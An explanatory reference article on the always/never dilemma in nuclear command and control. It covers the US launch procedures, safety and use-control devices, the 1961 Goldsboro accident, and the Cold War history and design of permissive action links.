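# The Always/Never Dilemma in Nuclear Command and Control

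## How nuclear weapons are ordered into use

Nuclear command and control is how a state decides whether to use its nuclear weapons and gets that decision to the people who would fire them. Its central difficulty is called the always/never dilemma. A state wants its weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never to work otherwise. Measures that make one of these more certain often make the other less certain. For example, a lock that stops a thief from using a weapon also slows down a crew that has been ordered to fire it.

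The political scientist Peter Feaver set out the phrase "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), and it is still used. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) describes the dilemma as a fundamental problem for every nuclear state. In the United States, only the president may order nuclear use. The order would go to the crews of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos, missile submarines at sea, and bombers.

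### Command, and the systems that carry it

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations, through established lines of command. NC3, which adds "communications", covers the sensors, links, command centers, people and procedures through which the president does this. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". When a president listens to advisers and chooses a response to a launch, that is NC2. The satellite that detected the launch, the line to the advisers and the aircraft that relays the order are part of NC3.

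Official usage is less consistent than this. The Department of Defense lists five functions under NC3 (monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them), while Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, lists the same five under NC2. The distinction is still useful because an enemy can wreck NC3 without removing anyone's authority to command.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives an estimate of 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and a Congressional Budget Office figure of $154 billion to sustain and modernize them from 2025 through 2034. A hardened core of these systems, called the "thin line", has to keep the president, the secretary of defense and senior commanders in contact through any kind of attack.

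The Pentagon says NC3 must ensure authorized use of nuclear weapons and prevent accidental and unauthorized use, which are the two halves of the always/never dilemma. *JP 3-72* (2020), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for nuclear operations, adds that nuclear forces, unlike conventional forces, need both centralized control and centralized execution.

### From warning to launch

Much of the planning behind an order happens long before any crisis. The president issues guidance on what nuclear forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn that guidance into more specific instructions, and military planners then choose targets and match weapons to them. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The resulting strike options go into a binder, the "black book", which stays near the president at all times. Planners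 at Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for the nuclear forces, keep revising the options, for example by removing missile silos that Russia has dismantled from the target list.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces what would happen next, drawing partly on interviews with General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff. Knight-Boyle borrows Feaver's distinction between cases in which the military wakes up the president and cases in which the president wakes up the military. The system developed around the possibility of a surprise Soviet attack, in which the military would wake up the president.

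The first warning of a missile attack comes from infrared satellites, which pick up the heat of rocket engines almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Ground stations process the data and pass it to Strategic Command, to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can then find the missiles in flight and estimate where they will land.

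The satellites and the radars work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to produce the same false reading in both. The official name for this cross-check is "dual phenomenology". Staff also call the sensor sites to confirm what the automated displays show. The final assessment of whether North America is under attack still depends on the NORAD commander's judgment of whether the data are valid.

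**Conference.** Kehler describes a graduated process in which duty officers bring in advisers to test the warning against other intelligence, then more senior people, and finally the president. In a massive attack without warning, the officer in charge would probably skip most of these steps and bring in the president immediately. The Pentagon command center reaches the president through the White House Military Office, and aides would probably hurry the president to a bunker, an aircraft or a car with secure communications.

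At this stage the call is an emergency conference, in which officials discuss the threat. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, it becomes a nuclear decision conference. An officer at the Pentagon command center runs this formal proceeding, and the head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the options. Any of the other advisers might be unreachable, and the president can ignore the advice of those who take part.

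A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "nuclear football", a briefcase weighing about 40 pounds. Aides have carried one since the late 1950s, according to the Arms Control Association's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'*. The briefcase holds secure communications equipment and the black book, which was a thick set of war plans until Jimmy Carter complained that nobody could make a quick decision from it. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified version to a diner's breakfast menu.

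The president can choose from the prepared strike options, wait to see whether the attack is real, or ask for something else. Planners can put together a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but they could not design one with hundreds of weapons in the middle of a crisis. If an attack is already on its way, experts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

The president then has to prove their identity to the command center with a code on a plastic card called the "biscuit". Some presidents keep the card in the football, and others carry it themselves. The code identifies the president but does not launch weapons, although popular accounts often call it the nuclear launch code.

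The command center turns the order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the number of the strike plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles and warheads. Staff could send it within a minute of hearing the president's decision. Crews who receive it take a sealed card from a safe and compare its codes with those in the message.

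What the crews do after that depends on the weapon:

- ICBM crews sit in underground launch centers, two officers to a crew and five crews to a squadron of 50 missiles. They enter the plan number, which gives the missiles their targets (in peacetime the missiles point at open ocean), unlock the missiles with the codes from the message, and turn their keys together at the set time. Turning the keys counts as a vote to launch, and two crews' votes are enough. The missiles could leave as little as two minutes after the order arrives.
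- On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe that holds the "fire-control" key. A launch reportedly takes four people: the captain and the officers in charge of navigation, missiles and launch control. The missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes.
- Bomber crews need a code from outside the aircraft as well. Without it they cannot complete the circuit that prepares their bombs or cruise missiles for arming.

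Nobody can recall or disarm an ICBM or a submarine missile once it has left.

If an attack destroys the Pentagon command center, control can pass to Strategic Command's own center or to aircraft. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, serves as a flying command post, and one is always ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, bombers and missile crews, and people on board can launch ICBMs themselves if the underground launch centers are out of action.

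Strategic Command tests this last stage and directly measures the "always" half of the dilemma. Its measure, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), is the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when told to.

When the president makes the first call, the order travels along the same route. The main difference is that no missiles are on their way, so the officers who take the call have time to ask questions. Kehler said he would have started by asking his own operations center why the president was calling about nuclear weapons.

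### Authority and ability

Using a nuclear weapon requires both authority, the right to order its use, and ability, the physical and technical means to carry out that order.

After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, Reagan was separated from the aide carrying the nuclear football, and hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card still in a pocket. He still had the right to order a strike, but he no longer had the card that would have identified him to the command center. The FBI later found the card in a hospital trash can. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his codes for months.

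In the reverse case, a field commander has a complete, unlocked weapon but no permission to fire it. Arceneaux finds this wherever a state gives its forces usable weapons in peacetime. The operators have the ability to use them at any time, "even if not the authority" to do so.

American missile crews live beside their weapons but cannot launch them on their own, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff require that the launch codes come from outside. The crews receive these codes in an Emergency Action Message, which includes authentication codes to show that the order is authorized and unlocking codes that let the crew carry it out. Without the right codes, a crew can neither verify an order nor carry it out. This protects against impostors but makes it harder for a president whose communications are failing to order a launch.

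### Accidental, unauthorized and mistaken use

"Never" covers several different failures, and a safeguard against one can be useless against another.

Accidental use is a detonation or launch that nobody intended, caused by a fault, fire, crash or mishandling. For example, a bomber might crash on takeoff and its burning fuel might set off one of its bombs. The defenses are mostly engineering. Designers put the parts essential to a nuclear explosion behind a physical barrier and control the way through it with "stronglinks", switches that operate only on a particular pattern of signals and lock up if they receive a wrong one. They also build in "weaklinks", parts that the weapon cannot work without and that fail early in an accident such as a fire. The weapon should already be unable to detonate by the time the heat can defeat the stronglinks. A separate sensor keeps the arming circuit from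 closing until the weapon has gone through the conditions of a real launch or release, such as the acceleration of a missile in flight.

Unauthorized use is the deliberate use of a weapon, without a valid order, by someone able to use it. For example, a commander might fire nuclear weapons rather than let advancing enemy troops capture them. A stronglink does little to stop a person who knows how to operate the weapon properly. The defenses against such a person are codes held elsewhere, a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, and reliability screening for everyone who handles one.

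Mistaken authorized use is a launch under a valid order based on false information. Radars and satellites indicate an attack that is not happening, and the president believes them and orders retaliation. The crews follow procedure, and the correct codes unlock the weapons. The Joint Chiefs' safety standards do not rule this out, since they forbid the deliberate arming or launching of a weapon "except when directed by the President".

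Preventing a mistaken order therefore depends on other safeguards: the comparison of satellite and radar data, the judgment of the officers who assess the warning, and the questions advisers manage to ask during the conference. Governments can also help each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches among the ways to lower the risk of inadvertent or accidental use. A country that knows about a test beforehand is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

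Knight-Boyle considers an accidental or unauthorized American launch extremely unlikely because of the locks, codes and multi-person procedures. She is much less confident about miscalculation, where the protection is people following procedure and being willing to object. Better sensors would reduce the danger but not remove it. Weaver told her that officials can have very high confidence that a warning is real, but there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty".

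## The two demands and why they conflict

Specialists call the "always" side positive control and the "never" side negative control. Positive control covers the measures that ensure crews use nuclear weapons when they receive a proper order, such as backup radio links and command aircraft that can take over from a destroyed headquarters. Negative control covers the measures that prevent an accident, or a person without a proper order, from setting off a weapon, such as codes, locks and rules against working alone.

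US officers have also used "positive control" for arrangements that hold a force back until an order comes. Burr (2010), introducing a set of declassified Air Force films, describes the "positive control (or fail-safe)" system of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles during the Cold War. Bombers that had taken off on a warning of attack would turn back unless their pilots received a "go" message. "Positive" here refers to the explicit order the crews needed to continue, but the system is negative control by the definitions above. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, avoids both terms, partly because other writers use them inconsistently.

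The bomber arrangement also shows how the two demands conflict. The head of the Air Force explained it to the Joint Chiefs in 1958, in a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Early warning was poor and decisions were slow, so a Soviet attack might catch the bombers on the ground. The Air Force wanted to launch them even on a doubtful warning, which was safe only if they would come back from a false alarm. A restraint on the crews therefore gave the bombers a better chance of surviving to carry out an order. But in tests the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a war the restraint might have sent one bomber in twenty home despite a valid order. The Air Force expected better communications to bring the figure close to 100%.

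### What an extra person costs

Requiring more people for a launch makes an unauthorized launch less likely but makes a valid order more likely to fail. Suppose a launch needs k people who act independently. Each has probability p of joining in a launch that nobody ordered, and probability q of failing to carry out a valid order, perhaps through refusal, a mistake or a broken radio. An unauthorized launch requires all k people to join in, so its probability is p^k. A valid order succeeds only if all k carry it out, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

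The table uses p = 0.001 and q = 0.02, which are illustrative values and not measurements.

| Who must act | Chance of an unauthorized launch | Chance that a valid order fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person alone | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Both of two people | 0.000001 | 0.0396 |
| All of three people | 0.000000001 | 0.0588 |
| Any two of three people | about 0.000003 | about 0.0012 |
| Any one of three people | about 0.003 | 0.000008 |

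Requiring a second person cuts the chance of an unauthorized launch by a factor of a thousand but roughly doubles the chance that a valid order fails. Requiring a third cuts the chance of an unauthorized launch by another factor of a thousand and raises the chance that a valid order fails to almost 6%. Each added person divides the first risk by a large factor but increases the second by a roughly fixed amount, which helps explain why requiring a second person is such a common safeguard.

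Compared with a single person, the "any two of three" arrangement makes an unauthorized launch more than 300 times less likely and a failed order about 17 times less likely. An unauthorized launch needs at least two people to act wrongly, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. A valid order fails only if at least two people fail, which has probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³.

With three people, raising the number required to launch from one to two to all three makes unauthorized launches rarer but failed orders more common. The trade-off is therefore strict only when the amount of redundancy is fixed. A state that pays for more people, launch centers and radio links can reduce both risks at once. American missile squadrons, in which any two of five crews can launch, work on this principle.

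In *What Do We Want From the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, calls for this kind of spending. He wants nuclear planners to care less about cost-effectiveness and more about redundancy and avoiding "common-mode failures", in which one fault disables several supposedly separate parts. All the figures in the table depend on the people being independent. A forged order that fooled one officer would probably fool the next, in which case the second officer would add much less than a factor of a thousand.

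### Protection against accidents and against people

Weapon designers apply the same multiplication to switches. A modern American warhead has two stronglinks, one that responds to the operator's signal and one that responds to the motions of a real flight. From tests and analysis, designers are confident that each would fail in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in an accident is below one in a million. To keep them independent, designers give each stronglink its own signal, so that one stray pattern cannot activate both.

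The American design goal is to limit the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion under normal conditions, such as storage, and one in a million under "abnormal" conditions, such as a crash or a fire. Weaklinks help to meet the goal for accidents. For example, the capacitors that store energy for the detonators can be built to fail at a fairly low temperature. Designers put weaklinks close to the stronglinks so that the same fire heats both.

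The signal that opens a stronglink can be a pattern of 24 events, each of one of two kinds. A random sequence of 24 events has about a 1 in 17 million chance of matching it. The pattern is not secret, since it only has to guard against accidental signals caused by fire, lightning or damaged wiring.

Use control refers to measures, such as coded locks, that prevent a thief or other unauthorized person from using a weapon. Arceneaux's dissertation similarly treats "always" as reliability and divides "never" into safety (against accidental use) and security (against unauthorized use).

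Safety devices and use controls also make "always" harder to guarantee in different ways. A stronglink adds a part that could break, but the crew can operate it on the spot. A secret code held elsewhere has to reach the crew, possibly during a nuclear war, over links that the enemy is trying to cut. Most of the tension between "always" and "never" therefore comes from use control. Safety also conflicts with "always", though, because a weapon is safest when it is disassembled, and it can't be used until it is put back together.

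In early American nuclear weapons, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed the bomb. In the late 1950s the military began to receive "sealed-pit" weapons, which left the factory complete and ready for use. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces what officials thought of the change. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor" because a weapon had "four separate control mechanisms". But a 1959 study at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of the engineering of American nuclear weapons, concluded that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military needed weapons ready for use.

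On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The breakup pulled out the pins that kept one bomb's generator from supplying power. That bomb's parachute opened and its arming sequence began, much as it would have in a real attack. A switch still set to "safe" prevented a nuclear explosion.

The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed to detonate. The impact with the ground turned the indicator on the bomb's arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the switch's contacts, which had to be intact for it to go off.

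In 1969, Parker Jones, the supervisor of nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident. He wrote in a memo, discussed by Arms Control Wonk (2013), that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. The public radio station KVPR (2013) quotes his best-known line, that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. Jones also concluded that this model of bomb was not safe enough for bombers on airborne alert (The Commercial Dispatch, *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961*, 2013).

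The first bomb's switch worked as designed, but the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and at Goldsboro the crash had turned the second bomb's switch to "armed". The bomb's safety devices were also not independent. An aircraft breaking up could pull pins and release a parachute much as a deliberate drop would, so a single event defeated several protections at once. Later stronglinks address this weakness by requiring a specific pattern of 24 events, which a crash is unlikely to produce.

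The one-in-a-million standard came out of a safety review in the late 1960s, but it did not make the existing weapons safe. When Sandia's experts examined the stockpile in the mid-1970s, they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons would be in an accident. Senior officials noted that no accidental nuclear detonation had ever happened and settled for more studies and gradual replacement. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and then named four weapons that needed urgent attention. The Defense Department accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979.

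Bombers flew with complete bombs to meet the "always" demand. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, wanted some armed bombers constantly in the air so that a Soviet missile attack on their bases could not destroy all of them. Power thought an accidental detonation extremely unlikely and asked in 1959 for "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. Airborne alert ended after two more B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed, off Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

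### Who can fire, and when

A state also has to decide who is able to use its weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep that ability to themselves, for instance by holding the codes or storing warheads away from missiles. Under delegative control, they give it to military commanders, who could then fire the weapons themselves.

The difference matters most when communications break down. Under assertive control the weapons stay unused, while under delegative control commanders can still fire them, which strategists call "failing deadly". Arceneaux distinguishes two ways a force might not fire. It "fails safe" if its leaders designed it not to fire when cut off, and "fails impotent" if they wanted a launch but the broken links prevented it. The two look the same from outside, but only failing impotent is a failure of "always".

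Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, objects to sorting states into these two groups, as he had done in earlier work. Someone in the armed forces has to fire the weapon, so every state hands over the ability to do so at some point, and he thinks the useful question is when. A state can look very cautious in peacetime and then loosen control within days of a crisis, a change that a single label doesn't capture.

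Arceneaux makes the same objection and replaces the two groups with three, according to when commanders gain the ability to use the weapons.

| Type of control | When commanders gain the ability | Example | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegative | In peacetime | United Kingdom | Accidental or unauthorized use |
| Conditional | Early in a crisis | North Korea | Unintended escalation |
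| Assertive | Late in a crisis | China | Decapitation |

A British missile submarine carries everything its crew needs to launch, and its missiles have no coded locks. Each prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", kept in a safe on board, with instructions for the captain if the government can no longer be reached. This arrangement makes retaliation very hard to prevent but relies heavily on the crew's discipline.

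Arceneaux classed both Russia and North Korea as conditional in 2023. Narang's description of Pakistan is the fullest account of how such a handover might happen. In peacetime, Pakistan appears to keep its weapons under tight central control, with warheads stored apart from missiles. If the Indian army mobilized, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range Nasr missiles and send them toward the front, perhaps with no physical lock to stop the units from firing. The brigadiers commanding the Nasr batteries would then be holding usable nuclear weapons for the first time, in the middle of a war. Narang writes that Pakistan might have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier who lost contact with the leadership would have to judge whether the country's survival was at stake.

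China has traditionally stored its warheads in a central depot, away from the missiles, and the chair of the Central Military Commission has to approve each step toward readiness. Its forces have reportedly practiced assembling weapons and launching them after a simulated nuclear attack on China. This system protects well against a rogue commander, but China can retaliate only if its leaders and their communications survive the attack.

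China's place in the table may change. In 2020 the US Defense Department interpreted China's interest in more missile silos as a sign that it wanted to be able to launch on warning, which requires keeping warheads on missiles rather than in depots.

Britain and China are at opposite ends of Narang's scale, yet he thinks both positions need an unusually strong command system. A state that gives its crews usable weapons every day needs great confidence in its safeguards and procedures, while a state that waits until after a nuclear attack needs communications that can survive one. Countries that switch in a crisis often cannot afford either kind of system, so they accept the danger of a sudden handover.

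The United States shows a limit of classifying countries only by when the handover happens. Narang treats it as the leading case of peacetime delegation, and the label fits well for much of the Cold War. Burr cites the memoir of a former Air Force pilot, Don Clawson, who wrote that B-52s had no electronic interlock to stop a crew from arming and dropping its bombs. The "fail-safe" rule told crews to return home unless they were ordered to attack, but they were physically able to ignore it.

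American missile crews today fit neither label. Their missiles are complete, which counts as delegative by Arceneaux's physical criterion, but the crews depend on outside codes, which counts as assertive by his technical one. A coded lock lets a state hand over a weapon while withholding part of the ability to use it, so a commander's control depends on what is handed over as well as when. The arrangement can also vary within one country. Narang suggests that India might keep tight control of its land-based missiles late into a war but give up control of a submarine's missiles as soon as it leaves port.

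### Civilian control as a third demand

Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third demand, that nuclear weapons be under the strictest civilian control, well beyond what applies to conventional weapons. They call the three demands together a "trilemma".

Civilian control overlaps with "never," since an officer who fires without an order violates both, but either can fail without the other. Suppose a president has authorized the use of nuclear weapons in advance if contact with Washington is lost. If contact is lost and a general fires within the terms of that permission, the use is authorized, so "never" holds, but a soldier has made the decision. If one of the Goldsboro bombs had exploded, "never" would have failed without any challenge to the president's authority over the armed forces.

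Civilian control is a separate demand because it concerns who may give a valid order, while "always" and "never" concern whether the weapons follow all valid orders and only valid orders. A military dictatorship could satisfy "always" and "never" perfectly without any civilian control.

Feaver and Geers seem undecided about how predelegation, the practice of giving commanders permission in advance, affects civilian control. They list as an advantage that it appears to reinforce that control. The president sets the conditions as tightly or loosely as he likes, and legal authority stays with elected leaders. But they also list as a drawback that it favors "always" at the expense of both "never" and civilian control. A commander who can order a launch while cut off must have everything needed to make the order look genuine, so the people further down the chain could not tell an unauthorized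 order from a proper one.

These statements are compatible if authority is distinguished from ability. Predelegation preserves the president's formal authority but gives the commander the practical ability to decide. How much civilian control remains depends on whether the commander's judgment in the crisis matches what the president would have wanted, and there is reason to expect the two to differ. Feaver and Geers point out that officers may want to use nuclear weapons to save their forces or territory, while civilian leaders may prefer to accept military losses to keep a war from escalating.

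A strike that a president ordered on a false warning would meet all three demands. Davis argues that an authorized decision should also be legitimate, rational and well informed. He writes that most of the work on nuclear command systems has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

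## Permissive action links: coded locks on the weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. American laboratories developed PALs around 1960 for weapons in Western Europe. The United States had promised those weapons to its NATO allies for use in a war, but American law required it to keep possession of them until then.

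### A sentry on the runway

In December 1957 NATO's leaders agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe. Allied forces would supply the aircraft and missiles, and American custodians would hold the warheads until ordered to release them. General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that, in Congress's view, a president could not legally transfer nuclear weapons to an ally in peacetime without a treaty or congressional approval. According to a Pentagon history published by the Nautilus Institute (2015), the military's working rule was that nobody should be able to get a weapon without permission except by "an act of force".

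With slower weapons, the custodians could meet this rule by keeping back an essential part, such as an arming plug, and inserting it only after a genuine order. But aircraft on alert had to be ready within 15 minutes, so NATO's commander could let units keep a few bombs on the aircraft.

In 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program, doubted that this was lawful. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft already gave the ally joint custody. Representative Chet Holifield thought the United States lost possession once "the wheels are up". The Pentagon maintained that its rules kept the weapons in American hands throughout.

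Members of the committee toured NATO bases in November and December 1960 with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. In the best-known story from the trip, whose details are hazy, the visitors found an allied aircraft on a runway, apparently in Germany, with a usable nuclear weapon on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When they asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

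Holifield recalled the trip at a closed 1962 hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which he now chaired. He said the United States had "just a token custody" of the weapons, and that members had worried about spies, saboteurs and a "Colonel's Revolt". Agnew had suggested an electronic lock with the master control in American hands.

The State Department knew little about these arrangements. Its officials wrote in February 1961 that the Pentagon had sent them the detailed custody agreements only a month earlier. NATO's commander had objected when they tried to look at the bases for themselves.

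Kennedy took office in January 1961 and stopped sending more warheads for allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, officials wanted permissive action links (PALs) to prevent "an Ally Seizing a Weapon" or "a Psychotic Attempt ...". Some officers also worried about their own superiors. General Horace Wade, who served under Thomas Power at Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable". But the first locks were for weapons in Europe, not for Power's bombers.

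In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum attached to the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four things a lock might do:

- stop a single mentally ill person from firing a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle
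- keep a weapon useless if an organized group or a foreign power seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards gave some protection against a lone individual. Full protection against seizure would need weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed those yet. He then gave Kennedy five options.

| Weapons to receive locks | Cost | Expected completion |
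| --- | --- | --- |
| Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| All weapons for allied forces | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| The above, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
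| The above, plus American forces in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

The program began out of fear that allies might seize the weapons. On June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, Kennedy chose the widest option, which also covered American forces. Including them more than doubled the cost, from $10.2 million to $23.4 million. He also ordered urgent research into better locks.

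Holifield said at the 1962 hearing that the program had gone further than his committee expected. Its members wanted protection against sabotage and espionage at allied bases, and thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships might cause needless delay.

### Possession without use

With a PAL, an allied squadron can have a complete bomb on its runway while an American commander elsewhere holds the code. Custodians had kept similar control by withholding the arming plug, but a code can be sent by radio, so nobody has to carry it to the weapon. Unlike a stronglink's signal pattern, the code must be secret.

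In July 1961, John Pender, a State Department lawyer, saw a legal gap in this idea. He argued that a lock could not stop anyone from seizing a weapon, so it might not settle the dispute with Congress over custody, but it would probably remove the main motive for seizing one. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, OpEdNews' reprint of the National Security Archive's notes on the documents, summarizes his argument.

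Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. A president could keep it at a high headquarters or release it to the American custodian beside the weapon. Releasing it would make the weapon as ready to use as an unlocked one, with the same risks. The control a PAL provides therefore depends mostly on who has the code.

The locks themselves improved over several generations. Published accounts differ on some details, but the main features are clear.

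| Type | Code length | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, more later | Later versions let two people each know half the code |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Control from an aircraft's cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code with limited tries |
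| Category D | 6 digits | Several codes for one weapon, including codes for training and for disabling it |
| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code, and disablement after repeated wrong entries |

Limiting the number of tries does as much for security as lengthening the code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. Someone who could test one every ten seconds would get through all of them in about 28 hours. A six-digit code would take about 116 days. But if the lock shut after five wrong guesses, a thief guessing at random would have only a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening a six-digit lock. (The ten seconds and five guesses are illustrative.)

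Split knowledge, in which two people each know half the code, also depends on these features. Someone who knows half of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left, which would take about 17 minutes to test, while someone who knows half of a twelve-digit code has a million left.

Assigning several codes to one weapon made dispersed forces easier to manage. Commanders could unlock a chosen group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked. Crews could practice with a training code that produced a realistic response without unlocking the weapon.

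A thief might also try to bypass the lock. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory began developing a weapon that would become unusable if someone tampered with its PAL, and by 1964 they had shown that the approach could work. The designers of Category D and F devices adopted it. A weapon disabled this way has to go back to the factory.

Experts in the 1980s believed that even a national weapons laboratory with a full set of drawings could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, describes a less absolute standard in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. He writes that officials assess every PAL by how long it would take someone to get around it. By that standard, a lock mainly gives the owner time to recover a stolen weapon.

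Disablement also adds a risk on the "always" side of the dilemma, because a crew under attack that repeatedly mistyped a valid code could disable its own weapon.

### Why the Joint Chiefs objected

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe, within the limits of the operational requirements imposed on them", meaning as safe as readiness allowed.

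General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, gave a more detailed version of the objection at the 1962 hearing. He agreed that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but he feared that a hurried program could leave American forces "disarmed in effect". He said communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and American troops might be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed the headquarters that was supposed to send the code.

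An earlier Joint Chiefs paper on the custody of these weapons had given Pender the opposite worry, that units in the field would use them "when and how they see fit" without waiting for the president. Lemnitzer saw dependence on a distant headquarters as a weakness, but for anyone who shared Pender's worry, it was a good reason to have locks.

Supporters of PALs replied that the locks could serve "always" as well as "never". Weapons kept in a few depots are easy to guard but also easy to destroy, so in a crisis commanders want to spread them among many units. This makes theft and unauthorized use more likely, but locks let commanders keep control of the dispersed weapons. This argument eventually helped to win over the military.

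A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose an attack would destroy 70% of weapons in a few depots but only 30% of weapons spread among many units. Suppose also that the code reaches each surviving locked weapon with probability c. The share of weapons that survive and can fire is then:

- 30% for unlocked weapons in depots
- 70% × c for locked, dispersed weapons
- 70% for unlocked, dispersed weapons.

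Locked, dispersed weapons do better than weapons kept in the depots if c is above 3/7, or about 43%. But they can never do better than unlocked, dispersed weapons. Locks therefore improve readiness only if leaders would otherwise refuse to disperse the weapons.

Kennedy's halt suggests they might refuse. The United States sent no substantial new supply of warheads for allied forces for more than a year, while officials studied how to protect them. But Kennedy then let the shipments resume before any PALs were in place.

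A plan for locks, together with pressure from allies, was enough to restart dispersal. At a May 1962 meeting, recorded in the National Security Archive's *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric said the administration would send about 1,000 more warheads, bringing the total for allied forces to about 1,580. Kennedy had given top priority to putting locks on the Jupiter missiles, but Gilpatric confirmed that the shipments would go ahead first. He conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse", but he thought the United States had to honor its commitment because it had already sold its allies the aircraft and missiles.

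PALs ease the always/never dilemma but do not remove it. The Joint Chiefs were right about any single weapon, since requiring a code cannot make it more likely to fire, but they were wrong about the whole force if leaders move weapons out of vulnerable depots because the weapons are locked. Distributing the codes still poses the same dilemma, because control weakens if many people hold them, but an enemy might kill all the holders if only a few do.

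Leaders can also release the codes early if they expect to lose contact with their forces, but that gives up the lock's protection just as the crisis becomes most dangerous. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense policy publication, lists PALs among the safeguards against unauthorized use before a president gives an order. It argues that the danger of an unauthorized launch grows after a first limited nuclear strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation.

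### Slow and uneven adoption

The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the program top priority, but installation was slow. The Jupiters in Turkey had been first in line for PALs, yet they had none during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's permission.

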